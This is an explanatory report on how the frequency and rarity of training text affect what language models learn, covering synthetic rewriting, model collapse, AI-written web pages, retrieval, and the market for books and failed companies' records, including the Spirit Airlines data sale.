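In one of these experiments, a transformer had to track four reorderings of five objects and give the final order without writing out the steps. It learned this almost perfectly from uneven data but failed to learn it from balanced data. A 0.6-billion-parameter model also did better with uneven data on four-step arithmetic, and uneven data sped up training by a smaller amount on invented school mathematics problems and on questions such as who is the teacher of Alice's instructor. The researchers usually assigned the frequencies at random, so the common skills weren't simply the easy ones. Rare skills were learned more slowly when the data was too uneven, so an intermediate exponent worked best.

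The experiments in *The Power of Power Law* used synthetic tasks with frequencies that the researchers chose, although the conference's plain-language summary describes the result as a win for "the natural, unbalanced distribution". The rare skills were also not rare in the way that facts can be. There are only 120 ways to reorder five objects, and with an exponent of 1.5 the rarest still appears in about one problem in 800. In the questions about Alice, the uneven frequencies applied to relations such as "teacher of", not to facts about particular people. The results support keeping plenty of common material so that a model learns to combine steps, but they provide little evidence about how it would learn a rare fact, such as which capacitor fails in one radio.

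### Common names and the recall of facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall with invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. A model with 44 million parameters first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common. Its progress then plateaued before it began to learn the details of individual people. The more people there were, the longer the plateau lasted.

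During the plateau, the model was developing the internal connections that let it look up a person's details from the name. The researchers confirmed this by training a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and the new model trained with them had no plateau.

Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau. It was shortest when the frequencies followed a power law with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8, somewhat more even than Zipf's law. After the plateau, equal frequencies worked best, because the model learned the rarest people last. The researchers got both benefits by training first on a subset of people and then on everyone equally. For factual recall, repeating common names therefore helps mainly at the beginning, and a developer who keeps the same uneven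 mixture throughout slows the learning of rare facts.

Uneven data can also bias a model towards common names and slow its learning. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 163-million-parameter models on web text mixed with a small number of sentences comparing countries. Early in training, a model asked whether France or Brazil is larger tended to pick France, which appears about three times as often in web text. Later it favoured whichever country came first or last in the question, and only then compared the areas. The models learned to compare areas sooner when the researchers evened out how often the countries appeared. The bias towards common names never vanished. The same three phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not in every task.

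The two kinds of task probably differ because a country's popularity is a clue to its size. In the OLMo-2 corpus, larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model can lower its loss by guessing the more famous one. Knowing which reordering is common doesn't help a model predict the final order of the objects.

Besides helping with facts, rare words can help models learn to use information in the prompt. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models learn this best when their training data has many rare tokens and when tokens recur in bursts within a document. A model can't rely on memory for a word it has rarely seen, so it has to use the surrounding text.

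### Specialised text from the start

Developers usually add specialised text by fine-tuning, which means training a finished general model further on a smaller collection. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tested whether also including that text in pretraining works better. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

The researchers pretrained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly from a general corpus. In some runs, between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens came from a specialised collection of about 300 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on that collection until its error on unseen specialised text stopped falling. The table compares the models that trained on specialised text from the start with those that did not.

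| Collection | Reduction in error on specialised text | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal results | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The paper's abstract describes the smaller model as beating the larger one on domains far from web text, but it did so only on mathematical proofs. The early mixture also raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice version of a mathematics test.

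Ordinary text seems to be part of why the method works. When models trained on specialised text alone, their error on unseen examples began to rise after about five passes. A model that had already gone through the same collection 33 times in pretraining, with the collection making up 5% of the text, overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model that had not trained on it before. The researchers think the general text around the specialised tokens kept the model from memorising them. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data helped but did not close the gap.

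In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, cutting the share of ordinary Japanese text from 10% to 0.1% raised the benefit of early translation examples from about 2% to 5%. This directly supports the idea that text is more useful when the rest of the corpus has less like it, although the test concerned a whole language rather than single facts.

### How the best share changes

The best share of specialised text fell as training got longer. With music notation, 10% was best for runs of under 30 billion tokens, and 2% was best beyond 240 billion. In a run of 240 billion tokens, the model sees the 300 million tokens of music notation 40 times at a 5% share and 16 times at a 2% share. The best share falls because a longer run repeats a fixed collection more often, so a developer who kept finding new specialised text would have less reason to reduce the share.

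Small collections did worse. With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, early mixing gave little benefit in long runs and sometimes did harm. Adding the 30-million-token collection at a 1% share during the last 20 billion tokens worked better; this took about seven passes. The same plan meant 67 passes over the 3-million-token collection, and the model overfitted. Late placement also helped recall in the *Hubble* experiments.

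Some developers already change the data mixture during training. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a three-stage plan that starts with broad, varied text and raises the share of high-quality mathematics and code in the later stages. Sorscher's perceptron similarly needed easy examples before hard ones were useful, and an equal mix of central and peripheral hosts beat either kind alone in one setting. These results and the biography experiments suggest that common text is most useful early in training, when the model learns the language and the recall mechanisms that rare facts depend on. After that, additional common text becomes less useful and additional rare text more useful, until the model has repeated the rare text too often.

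Most obscure material, though, is small enough that a developer can include it while displacing almost no common text. Thirty million tokens of repair notes, repeated 16 times, would fill less than 0.002% of a 30-trillion-token run like Microsoft's. The smallest share DatologyAI tested was 0.1%, more than 50 times larger, and it is unknown whether a model would learn much from notes that make up so little of its training data.

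## Rewriting rare text for training, or looking it up when needed

Two techniques change the value of a single rare document. A developer can have a model restate a small collection in many different forms and train on the results, which gives the collection more weight without repeating the same words. The developer can also leave the collection out of training and let the finished model search for it when someone asks.

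### Why varied wording works where repetition fails

Before measuring storage capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li tested how wording affects recall, using invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each person had one six-sentence biography, which gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in that order. They trained a model until it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people. When asked the same questions about the other half, it got 9.7% right. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, did no better after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

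Changing the wording and the order of the sentences made a very large difference.

| Biographies used in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One text per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One text per person, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded texts, fixed order | 41% |
| One text in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded texts, random order | 96.6% |

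To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the model's internal state partway through a biography. When each person had one fixed biography, the classifier predicted the right employer about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing, until it reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had learned which employer follows a given birth date, city and university, but had not linked the employer to the person's name. When each person had five reworded and reordered biographies, the classifier could predict all six details as soon as the name appeared. A question gives only the name, so the model needs that link to answer it.

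Two other results suggest that a frontier model probably learns more from a single page than this model did. When the pretraining text included questions about half of the people, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. Varied biographies for some people also improved recall of people who had only one. A frontier corpus contains plenty of question-and-answer pages and many accounts of famous people's lives. Allen-Zhu and Li still advise developers to rewrite rare but important text before pretraining. A small model can do the rewriting because the facts are already in the text.

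### Turning 1.3 million tokens into 455 million

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, applied the idea to real documents. They point out that a model can learn linear algebra from lecture notes, forum discussions and computer code as well as textbooks, while a new area of mathematics may have only a few textbooks. Their source was a set of 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, and their method has three steps:

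1. GPT-4 reads a document and lists the people, places and concepts in it.
2. For every pair and every group of three on the list, GPT-4 reads the document again and writes a passage on how those items relate.
3. Llama 3 8B, a finished model with 8 billion parameters, continues pretraining on two passes over the new text, mixed with ordinary web text.

A document with 20 listed items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the rewritten text grows quickly. Yang and colleagues produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every source token.

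The researchers tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents, without giving it access to them. Training with their method raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Each doubling of the generated text gave the same gain in accuracy. Plain paraphrasing helped less for the same number of tokens, and the researchers stopped it at 38 million. Training on the original documents alone made the model worse than it had been before.

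Some of the gain may have come from what GPT-4 already knew, since it answered 51.3% of the questions without the documents. But the smaller model finished above that score, so it must have learned a good deal from the documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) later showed that a model can generate extra pretraining text for itself from a fixed collection of human-written text, without relying on a stronger model.

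Yang and colleagues also worked out a limit to the method. They treat the source as a set of direct links between things, where each thing links to *λ* others on average. A generated passage can join two things if a chain of links in the source connects them. The share of pairs that the model can eventually learn is about

(1 − *ρ*)², where *ρ* is the smallest solution of *ρ* = e^(*λ*(*ρ* − 1))

This gives 34% for *λ* = 1.5, 63% for *λ* = 2 and 88% for *λ* = 3. Rewriting adds nothing that a reader couldn't deduce from the source. A parts list with unrelated entries would therefore gain less than a repair diary that connects symptoms, parts and causes.

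### Letting the model choose how to study

Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley replaced the fixed prompts with a method they call Active Reading (*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, 2025). A model first reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as a timeline for a historical period, a self-test or an analogy. It then applies each strategy separately, writing a new training text each time.

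One study used the 3,449 questions with answers in Wikipedia from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 4 billion words generated from the relevant articles. A separate test used questions about companies' financial filings.

| Training text | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Source documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
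| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, told what the test is like | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| None, but the document is in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

In a sample of 100 questions, every method's generated text contained most of the answers once the method had produced about 75 passages per document, so the weaker methods did not do worse simply because they left answers out. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading works better because its texts share fewer phrases with one another.

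This is good evidence that restatement can teach a model facts it was trained on but did not retain. It is weaker evidence about singletons, because every large model has already trained on Wikipedia several times. Restatement also took on the order of half a million words per article.

When the researchers added sixteen times as many articles, still under 2% of Wikipedia, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by making much larger parameter changes at each training step and mixing in a larger share of ordinary web text. They then generated a trillion tokens from all 6 million articles, added a trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained on the mixture four times, for a total of 8 trillion tokens, more than half as many as in the model's original training. Its score on the whole of SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for a Llama model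 with 405 billion parameters and 24.9% for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion.

That result bears on Li's finding that newer models know no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. An 8-billion-parameter model had room for many more facts but lacked enough varied mentions of them. On TriviaQA, which tests better-known facts, the score rose only from 64.3% to 68.5%.

### Rewriting whole crawls

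Developers now use rewriting on a much larger scale, mostly to increase the supply of good text. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) combines 4.4 trillion tokens of real web text with 1.9 trillion tokens of rewrites. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote the worst pages as encyclopedia-style prose and the best in five forms, including question-and-answer pairs and lists of facts.

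A model trained on eight copies of the best pages averaged 55.8% on ten tests, and replacing four of the copies with rewrites raised the average to 56.7%. Rewriting the worst pages raised the average from 52.5% to 54.0%, which suggests that some of the noisy pages filters discard are worth rewriting. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model introduced false information, but they did not check the rewrites against the originals.

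Rewriting can also lose details. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote web documents averaging 1,243 tokens as encyclopedia articles averaging 708. Some of the lost text was surely padding, but summaries also tend to drop details like the number of one capacitor. This hardly matters for a common fact, since other pages state it. A developer who rewrites a singleton needs to keep the original in the corpus and check the rewrites against it. If the original is wrong, a hundred rewrites will repeat the mistake, and no other page will have the correct version.

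DatologyAI, the data-curation company behind *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tested whether rewriting can replace fresh text. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), it trained billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their accuracy on 14 tests:

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different real tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion good tokens plus rewrites of weaker pages | 48.6% |
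| 10 billion good tokens plus rewrites of the same pages | 49.2% |
| The company's full method | 50.4% |

Rewriting pages that the model already had worked slightly better than rewriting new pages of lower quality, which is evidence against collecting obscure pages in bulk. However, the tests provide little evidence about rare facts, and part of the gain probably came from format. The company estimated that only 2.7% of web text is conversational, while many of the tests consist of questions and answers.

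Two papers from 2026 make the rewriting more selective. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compares prompts, rewriting models and source texts, and uses the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* trains a model until it stops improving, then retrains the rewriting model to produce text that is faithful to its source and covers what the first model has not yet learned. If this works as intended, rewriting should shift over time from familiar material to rarer text in the corpus.

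### What rewriting does to the value of a rare page

If the radio collector's note is accurate, a developer can rewrite it for training instead of finding hundreds of other pages that mention the capacitor. This makes the note more valuable, because a model can now learn from a single page what it would otherwise have missed, but rewriting still depends on someone having recorded the fact.

Rewriting produces so much text that it works much better for a small collection that someone has judged accurate and useful than for a huge crawl of little-linked sites. At Yang and colleagues' ratio of 350 to 1, 30 million tokens of repair notes would become 10.5 billion tokens, about 0.035% of a 30-trillion-token run. A trillion tokens of miscellaneous obscure pages would become 350 trillion, more than ten times the whole run.

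### Model collapse

A rewrite starts from a real document, unlike text that a model writes freely. Models trained on freely written model text can get worse from one generation to the next, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses the rare part of its training data (the tail), from a late stage, in which its output narrows to a few forms.

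The chance of losing a rare item is 37% after one generation and grows with each further one. If every model learns the exact frequencies in its corpus and generates an equally large corpus for the next, with no human text added, a fact expected to appear once has an 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations. The chance is 18% for a fact expected ten times and about one in 30 million for one expected a hundred times. After enough generations, only one item would remain. Real models lose information faster because they also make mistakes in learning.

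In the language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for that text, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers generated text by searching for the most probable continuation. This method drops unusual wording by design, so it probably sped up the loss of such wording. Discouraging repeated phrases made the later models even worse.

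The main reply, from Gerstgrasser and colleagues in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), is that developers can add generated text to real text instead of replacing it. This is closer to actual practice, since developers generally keep old crawls. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model trained this way still did worse than one trained purely on real data. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough share of real data.

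The two sides are partly measuring different things. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions of collapse in use, from any rise in error to the disappearance of tail data, and notes that the second can be subtle. Average error can stay under control while a model forgets facts that barely affect the average. Two other papers from 2026 support this concern:

- *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that repeated training on a model's own instructions can strengthen skills it already had and weaken those with little support.
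- Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital or bank that filters generated text by comparing it with its own records. The records cover only part of the field, so the filter removes rare cases from elsewhere, and diversity falls faster.

Mixing in human text thus seems to prevent the dramatic failure, but whether it protects the tail depends on whether the human text still contains it.

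### How much of the web is model-written

The best measurement of AI text on the web is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran AI detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives between 2019 and August 2026. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by August 2026, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

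Other estimates vary widely. Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages sampled in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 32.8%. Pew used only one detector, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of text, but it is unclear how much of the gap these choices explain. The share is much higher among new pages. Pew's figure was 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026). The firm Graphite found that mainly AI-generated articles have made up around half of new English articles since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

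For rare text, the most important finding is that AI-written pages are more common on the least central domains. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank and divided them into six tiers. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least central tier, which holds 90% of domains. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79% of the rise in AI text since 2021. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explain almost none of the gap between tiers.

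People who search the edge of the web for human knowledge are therefore searching where model-written text is most common. Much of that text will restate what models already know. But the estimates only cover who or what worded a page, and a page worded by a model can still contain new information. For example, the AI-edited site of a Louisville dog-walking service may be the only source for its prices.

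Old crawls avoid most of the problem. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers who collected the web before language models became popular have a lasting advantage. A 2006 copy of the radio page is almost certainly human-written, and its date is better evidence of that than any detector's output.

### Looking it up instead

Retrieval means finding a document when someone asks a question and giving it to the model to read. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) argues for using retrieval on obscure subjects. The study turned facts from Wikidata into questions, scored each by the popularity of its subject, and had the system decide for each question whether to search. A model can usually answer questions about a famous person from memory, so searching mostly helps with subjects that are rare in its training data.

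Later results suggest that retrieval is hard to beat. Yang and colleagues let their small model search the 265 documents, and the right one was among the top eight results for 99.6% of questions. Accuracy was 60.4% with search alone, 56.2% with the extra training alone and 62.6% with both, so training on 455 million tokens added only 2.2 points once the model could search. Most of the remaining errors came from how the model read the documents, since GPT-4 got 86.1% when given the right one.

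Lin and colleagues reach a similar view. With the right article in the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 90.6% of the Wikipedia questions, and they report that modern search systems come close to that. Retrieval needs only one copy of a page, which the model can't forget and the developer can correct by editing a file.

The systems in these tests searched small collections known to hold the answers. On the open web, a search engine must already have found the radio page, and it has the same difficulty as any other crawler in finding a site that nobody links to. Searching also takes time and computing power for every question. Lin and colleagues add that simple retrieval does poorly on complex or indirect questions.

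Training on rare text helps most when the user doesn't know what to ask for. Someone who reports a hum from an old receiver may not know its model number, and a search for "radio hum" will bring up general advice. A model trained on the collector's notes might identify the capacitor as a likely cause and search for that. Similarly, after training, Yang and colleagues' model could describe how dentistry in the United States had changed, drawing on an article that the question didn't mention. A model that guesses instead of detecting a gap in its knowledge may not search at all.

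The evidence is mixed on whether training teaches skills while retrieval supplies only facts. Retrieving a theorem doesn't give a model practice in writing proofs, and adding specialised text early in pretraining did lower error on unseen proofs. But giving the model the document worked better than training on it for the company filings, where questions depend on particular documents and many need reasoning as well as recall. The model scored 44.4% when given the document and at most 26.8% after training on it.

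Public search cannot reach some text, such as a manufacturer's internal service manuals. The manufacturer can let a general model search the manuals without giving the developer a copy, but the model can then use them only when answering the manufacturer's staff. To use them in answers to anyone else, the developer needs the manufacturer's permission, whether to train on the manuals or only to search them.

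## Buying text that is not on the open web

Developers have to buy text that crawlers can't reach or get its owner's permission to use it. *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*, a 2024 Reuters report, described an early version of this market, in which the image-hosting site Photobucket was negotiating to sell its users' pictures and videos. One buyer wanted more than a billion videos, more than the site had. By 2026 the trade had spread to printed books and to the emails and chat messages of companies that had closed.

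### Printed books

ISBNdb runs a database of books listed by ISBN. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that the firm was offering to find printed books in bulk for AI developers and promising that they would be free of model-written text. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) reported that the offer covered books from before 2022, in lots of 1,000 to 1 million. Nine days after the story, ISBNdb took down the pages with the offer. It told 404 Media that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the offer had been "a test of market interest". The episode shows that one firm expected demand, but not that anyone bought anything.

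Firmer evidence of actual buying dates from August. A bookseller had received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace, and suspected that the anonymous customer was an AI company. The seller let reporters hide an Apple AirTag in one of the books. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* reports that the tag led to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where workers cut the bindings off books and scan the loose pages for AI training, destroying the books. Willison noted that Amazon workers' posts in online forums confirmed what the site does, and a worker there later described the job in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*.

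These buyers don't seem to be seeking out rare books, despite the headline. FlowingData quotes the reporter Emanuel Maiberg, who writes that the workers scan each book's barcode or ISBN before its contents. Booksellers suspect that AI companies are working through the list of ISBNs to scan every printed book in the world. One bookseller told Maiberg that the very large orders never included very rare books without an ISBN.

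ISBNs came into use around 1970, so an older book has one only if a publisher reissued it. A buyer who works through a list of ISBNs will get an enormous range of titles, many of them obscure, but will never order a 1950s repair manual that went out of print in 1960. Convenience is at least as likely a reason for this as a judgment that such books aren't worth having. An ISBN lets a program match titles to sellers' stock and skip the ones already scanned, while somebody has to identify a book without one by hand.

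*This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* (Sataua, 2026) describes an email that a company called 2077AI sent to Dutch booksellers, with a spreadsheet of 3,001 titles to be shipped to China. Most dated from 2020 and 2021 and came from academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Routledge, on subjects from engineering to medicine. The email didn't mention AI, and 2077AI didn't answer Fortune's questions, so the purpose is unconfirmed. The choice would make sense for AI training, because specialist academic books sell few copies, little of their text is free online, and these came out shortly before ChatGPT. But the 3,001 titles could also be part of a much longer list covering other years. Booksellers in Germany and Switzerland reported similar orders. Zoom Books, a Canadian company named in some of those reports, said its purchases were ordinary recycling and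 trading.

Books can supply only a small part of a training run. A 100,000-word book has about 133,000 tokens, so a million of them would have about 133 billion, or 0.4% of the 30 trillion tokens that Microsoft used. It isn't clear that those tokens would teach a model more than well-filtered web pages, which have sometimes proved better training data than curated books and papers in experiments. But those experiments tested general ability, and a model could learn many facts that only books contain without scoring higher on such tests.

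Buying paper copies also has a legal advantage. Court records made public in 2025 show that Anthropic bought millions of books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and threw away the originals. A federal judge ruled that training on legally purchased books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. The ruling did not protect Anthropic's downloads from pirate libraries, and the company settled those claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, which is far more than a second-hand copy costs.

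Anthropic told Sataua that it buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. This fits the ISBN pattern. But the denial concerns books that collectors prize, and an ordinary paperback can also contain facts that hardly any other source records.

### Scanned library books

Libraries offer another route to printed text, one that doesn't destroy the books. Harvard's *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google had scanned in the Harvard Library from 2006 onwards. Their 242 billion tokens, about 246,000 per volume, would make up 0.8% of a training run like Microsoft's. The scanned collection spans more than 250 languages, so it may be most useful for languages with little text online.

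*The Common Pile* (2025) combined library books, scientific papers, code and other text that is openly licensed or out of copyright. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of it, did about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size. The Common Pile models were still far behind the frontier, even in 2025.

In the United States, copyright in books from the early twentieth century lasts 95 years, so by 2026 everything published up to 1930 was free to use. A bulk buyer working from ISBNs starts with books from about 1970. This leaves a gap of some forty years, which would include any printed manual for the radio collector's 1950s receiver. Some books from those decades are also free because their owners never renewed the copyright, but a library has to check each title before releasing it.

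### The records of failed companies

The largest known sale of company records came after Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, shut down in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal data with a bid of $10 million, beating a $7.5 million bid from Mercor, which recruits experts and sells training data to AI developers. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) lists about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, along with audits, presentations and financial databases. George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026) also lists about 30 million lines of code. The sale excluded the airline's 97.5 million passenger profiles.

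Most sellers are much smaller. Some firms that help startups close down now also sell the startups' data. beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* quotes Forbes on cielo24, a captioning company that sold thirteen years of chat messages, emails and support tickets as it closed. SimpleClosure, the firm that arranged that sale, has handled more than 150 data deals since April and expects to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

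Buyers also approach companies that are still running. According to 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article in a Chinese financial daily, Mercor wrote to the founder of the startup Warmly eight days after the announcement that HubSpot would acquire it. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's chats, code, files and meeting transcripts, and the founder refused. Protege, a company that helps businesses sell their data, had arranged at least $100 million of deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

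| Records | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines' emails, chats, documents and code | $10 million | Sold to Google |
| Operating companies' internal files, in brokers' pitches | $350,000 to $1.8 million, one mention of $2 million | Offers |
| Warmly's chats, code, files and transcripts | Up to $300,000 | Refused |
| One crypto startup's code | About $25,000 | Sold |
| The same startup's workspace data | Probably about $15,000 | Payment pending |
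| A typical failed startup's archive | $10,000 to $100,000 | Sold |

The highest figures after Spirit's are offers, and most actual sales are for tens of thousands of dollars. Even that range looks high, because Heise's *Lucrative internal data*, citing Forbes, reports both the range and a total of just over $1 million for almost 100 archives, an average of little more than $10,000.

The brokers' numbers need the most caution, because brokers have a reason to quote high figures when persuading companies to sell their files. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarises pitches in which brokers described public data as exhausted and put developers' spending on private data at more than $45 billion. That is over six times willdepue's estimate of what AI companies pay data vendors in a year, though the two figures may cover different periods.

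### What the prices reflect

Rarity alone does not easily explain these prices. Google paid about 1.7 cents for each Spirit email or chat message, or about $330 per million tokens, assuming an average of 50 tokens per message and ignoring the documents and code. A second-hand book bought for $10 costs about $75 per million tokens before scanning. On these rough assumptions, Google paid over four times as much per token for an airline's internal messages as it would have for edited books. A 30-trillion-token corpus would cost $10 billion at the Spirit price, so buying text at that price can't replace the web as the main source of pretraining text.

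Buyers most likely want the records to train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The Chinese article gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The support ticket records the problem, the chat shows engineers working out the cause, an email contains the solution, and the code archive holds the change that fixed it. A developer could give an agent the ticket and a copy of the systems, let it attempt the repair, and score the result against what the engineers did. Newsroom America reports that Surge AI, a data company, buys records to build practice environments like this. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, said that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined, if its conversations have enough variety and depth.

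Nearly every message in such an archive is unique, but hardly anyone else would need the facts in them, such as who swapped a shift at Spirit on a particular Tuesday. Google has agreed to have much of this detail removed before it receives the data. The remaining text shows how people handle delays, invoices and broken software, which is familiar in thousands of offices but seldom appears in public. The purchases therefore support willdepue's case for undocumented know-how much more than the case for collecting obscure web pages.

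In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, a reporter describes being approached by a "data procurement worker". A journalist's notes may well contain facts that nobody else has written down.

Prices also depend on the text's age and legal risk. ISBNdb's main selling point was that older text is free of model output. Cielo24's thirteen-year archive would have the same advantage for its older messages, while anything an office wrote in 2025 or 2026 may be partly a model's work. On legal risk, at least one court ruling supports the use of lawfully bought books, but no such ruling covers company archives. The lawyer Greg Ewing called such data "legally radioactive" in the MIT Technology Review article. If buyers take that risk seriously, company records sell for less than they otherwise would, and their prices understate what buyers expect to gain.

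A price reflects only what a buyer expects the data to be worth. In one auction with two known bids, Google thought the data was worth at least $10 million, and Mercor's last bid was $7.5 million. Pricing remains uncertain, and no company has released a test comparing real company records with alternatives such as tasks that experts or models have written. A fair test would train one agent on each kind of material at equal cost, then compare them on work from a company whose records neither agent had trained on. The nearest published evidence is DatologyAI's test of specialised text in pretraining, but the text it used had little in common with office chat.

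### The people who wrote the messages

The union for Spirit's flight attendants, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, objected to the sale in court. According to Hong (2026), in *‘Adding insult to injury’*, it wanted anything that could identify workers removed but did not try to stop the sale. It pointed out that the sale agreement protected "consumer" data, although the archive consisted mostly of employees' records. Google replied that a third party would remove all personal information before handing the data over.

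The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* found two problems in the original sale agreement. Google would choose and pay the firm that anonymised the data, and the process had to preserve "referential integrity across the data set". This normally means each person or record gets the same replacement label wherever it appears. For example, if one flight attendant's name becomes "Employee 4127", it does so in every email, rota and chat.

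An agent can't learn how a repair went unless it can tell that the engineer in the chat is the one who changed the code. But consistent labels also make the records hard to anonymise, because they let someone collect everything Employee 4127 wrote. If those messages mention a small crew base, a promotion in March and a wedding in June, a former colleague will know who it is. The union warned of this in CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction* and extended the concern to small groups of workers.

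In an October letter published by Rep. Hoyle's office (2026), members of Congress asked Google and Spirit to leave out payroll records, timecards, training records and any Microsoft 365 content containing flight attendants' information. They also wanted workers to have a say in how the data was anonymised.

Google conceded part of this, agreeing to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, must review the cleaned data, and Google may not try to identify anyone in it. The emails and Teams messages stayed in the sale. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale eight days later (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

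Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that the danger comes from later copies, licences and breaches, since somebody eventually finds a way to connect the details. Research on recall suggests he is right to worry more about the dataset than about the model, because a model rarely learns a fact from a single mention and probably could not recite most of what Employee 4127 wrote. The risk from the model grows if a developer rewrites the archive in many forms to help a model learn it, because the rewriting also repeats any personal details that the cleaning missed.

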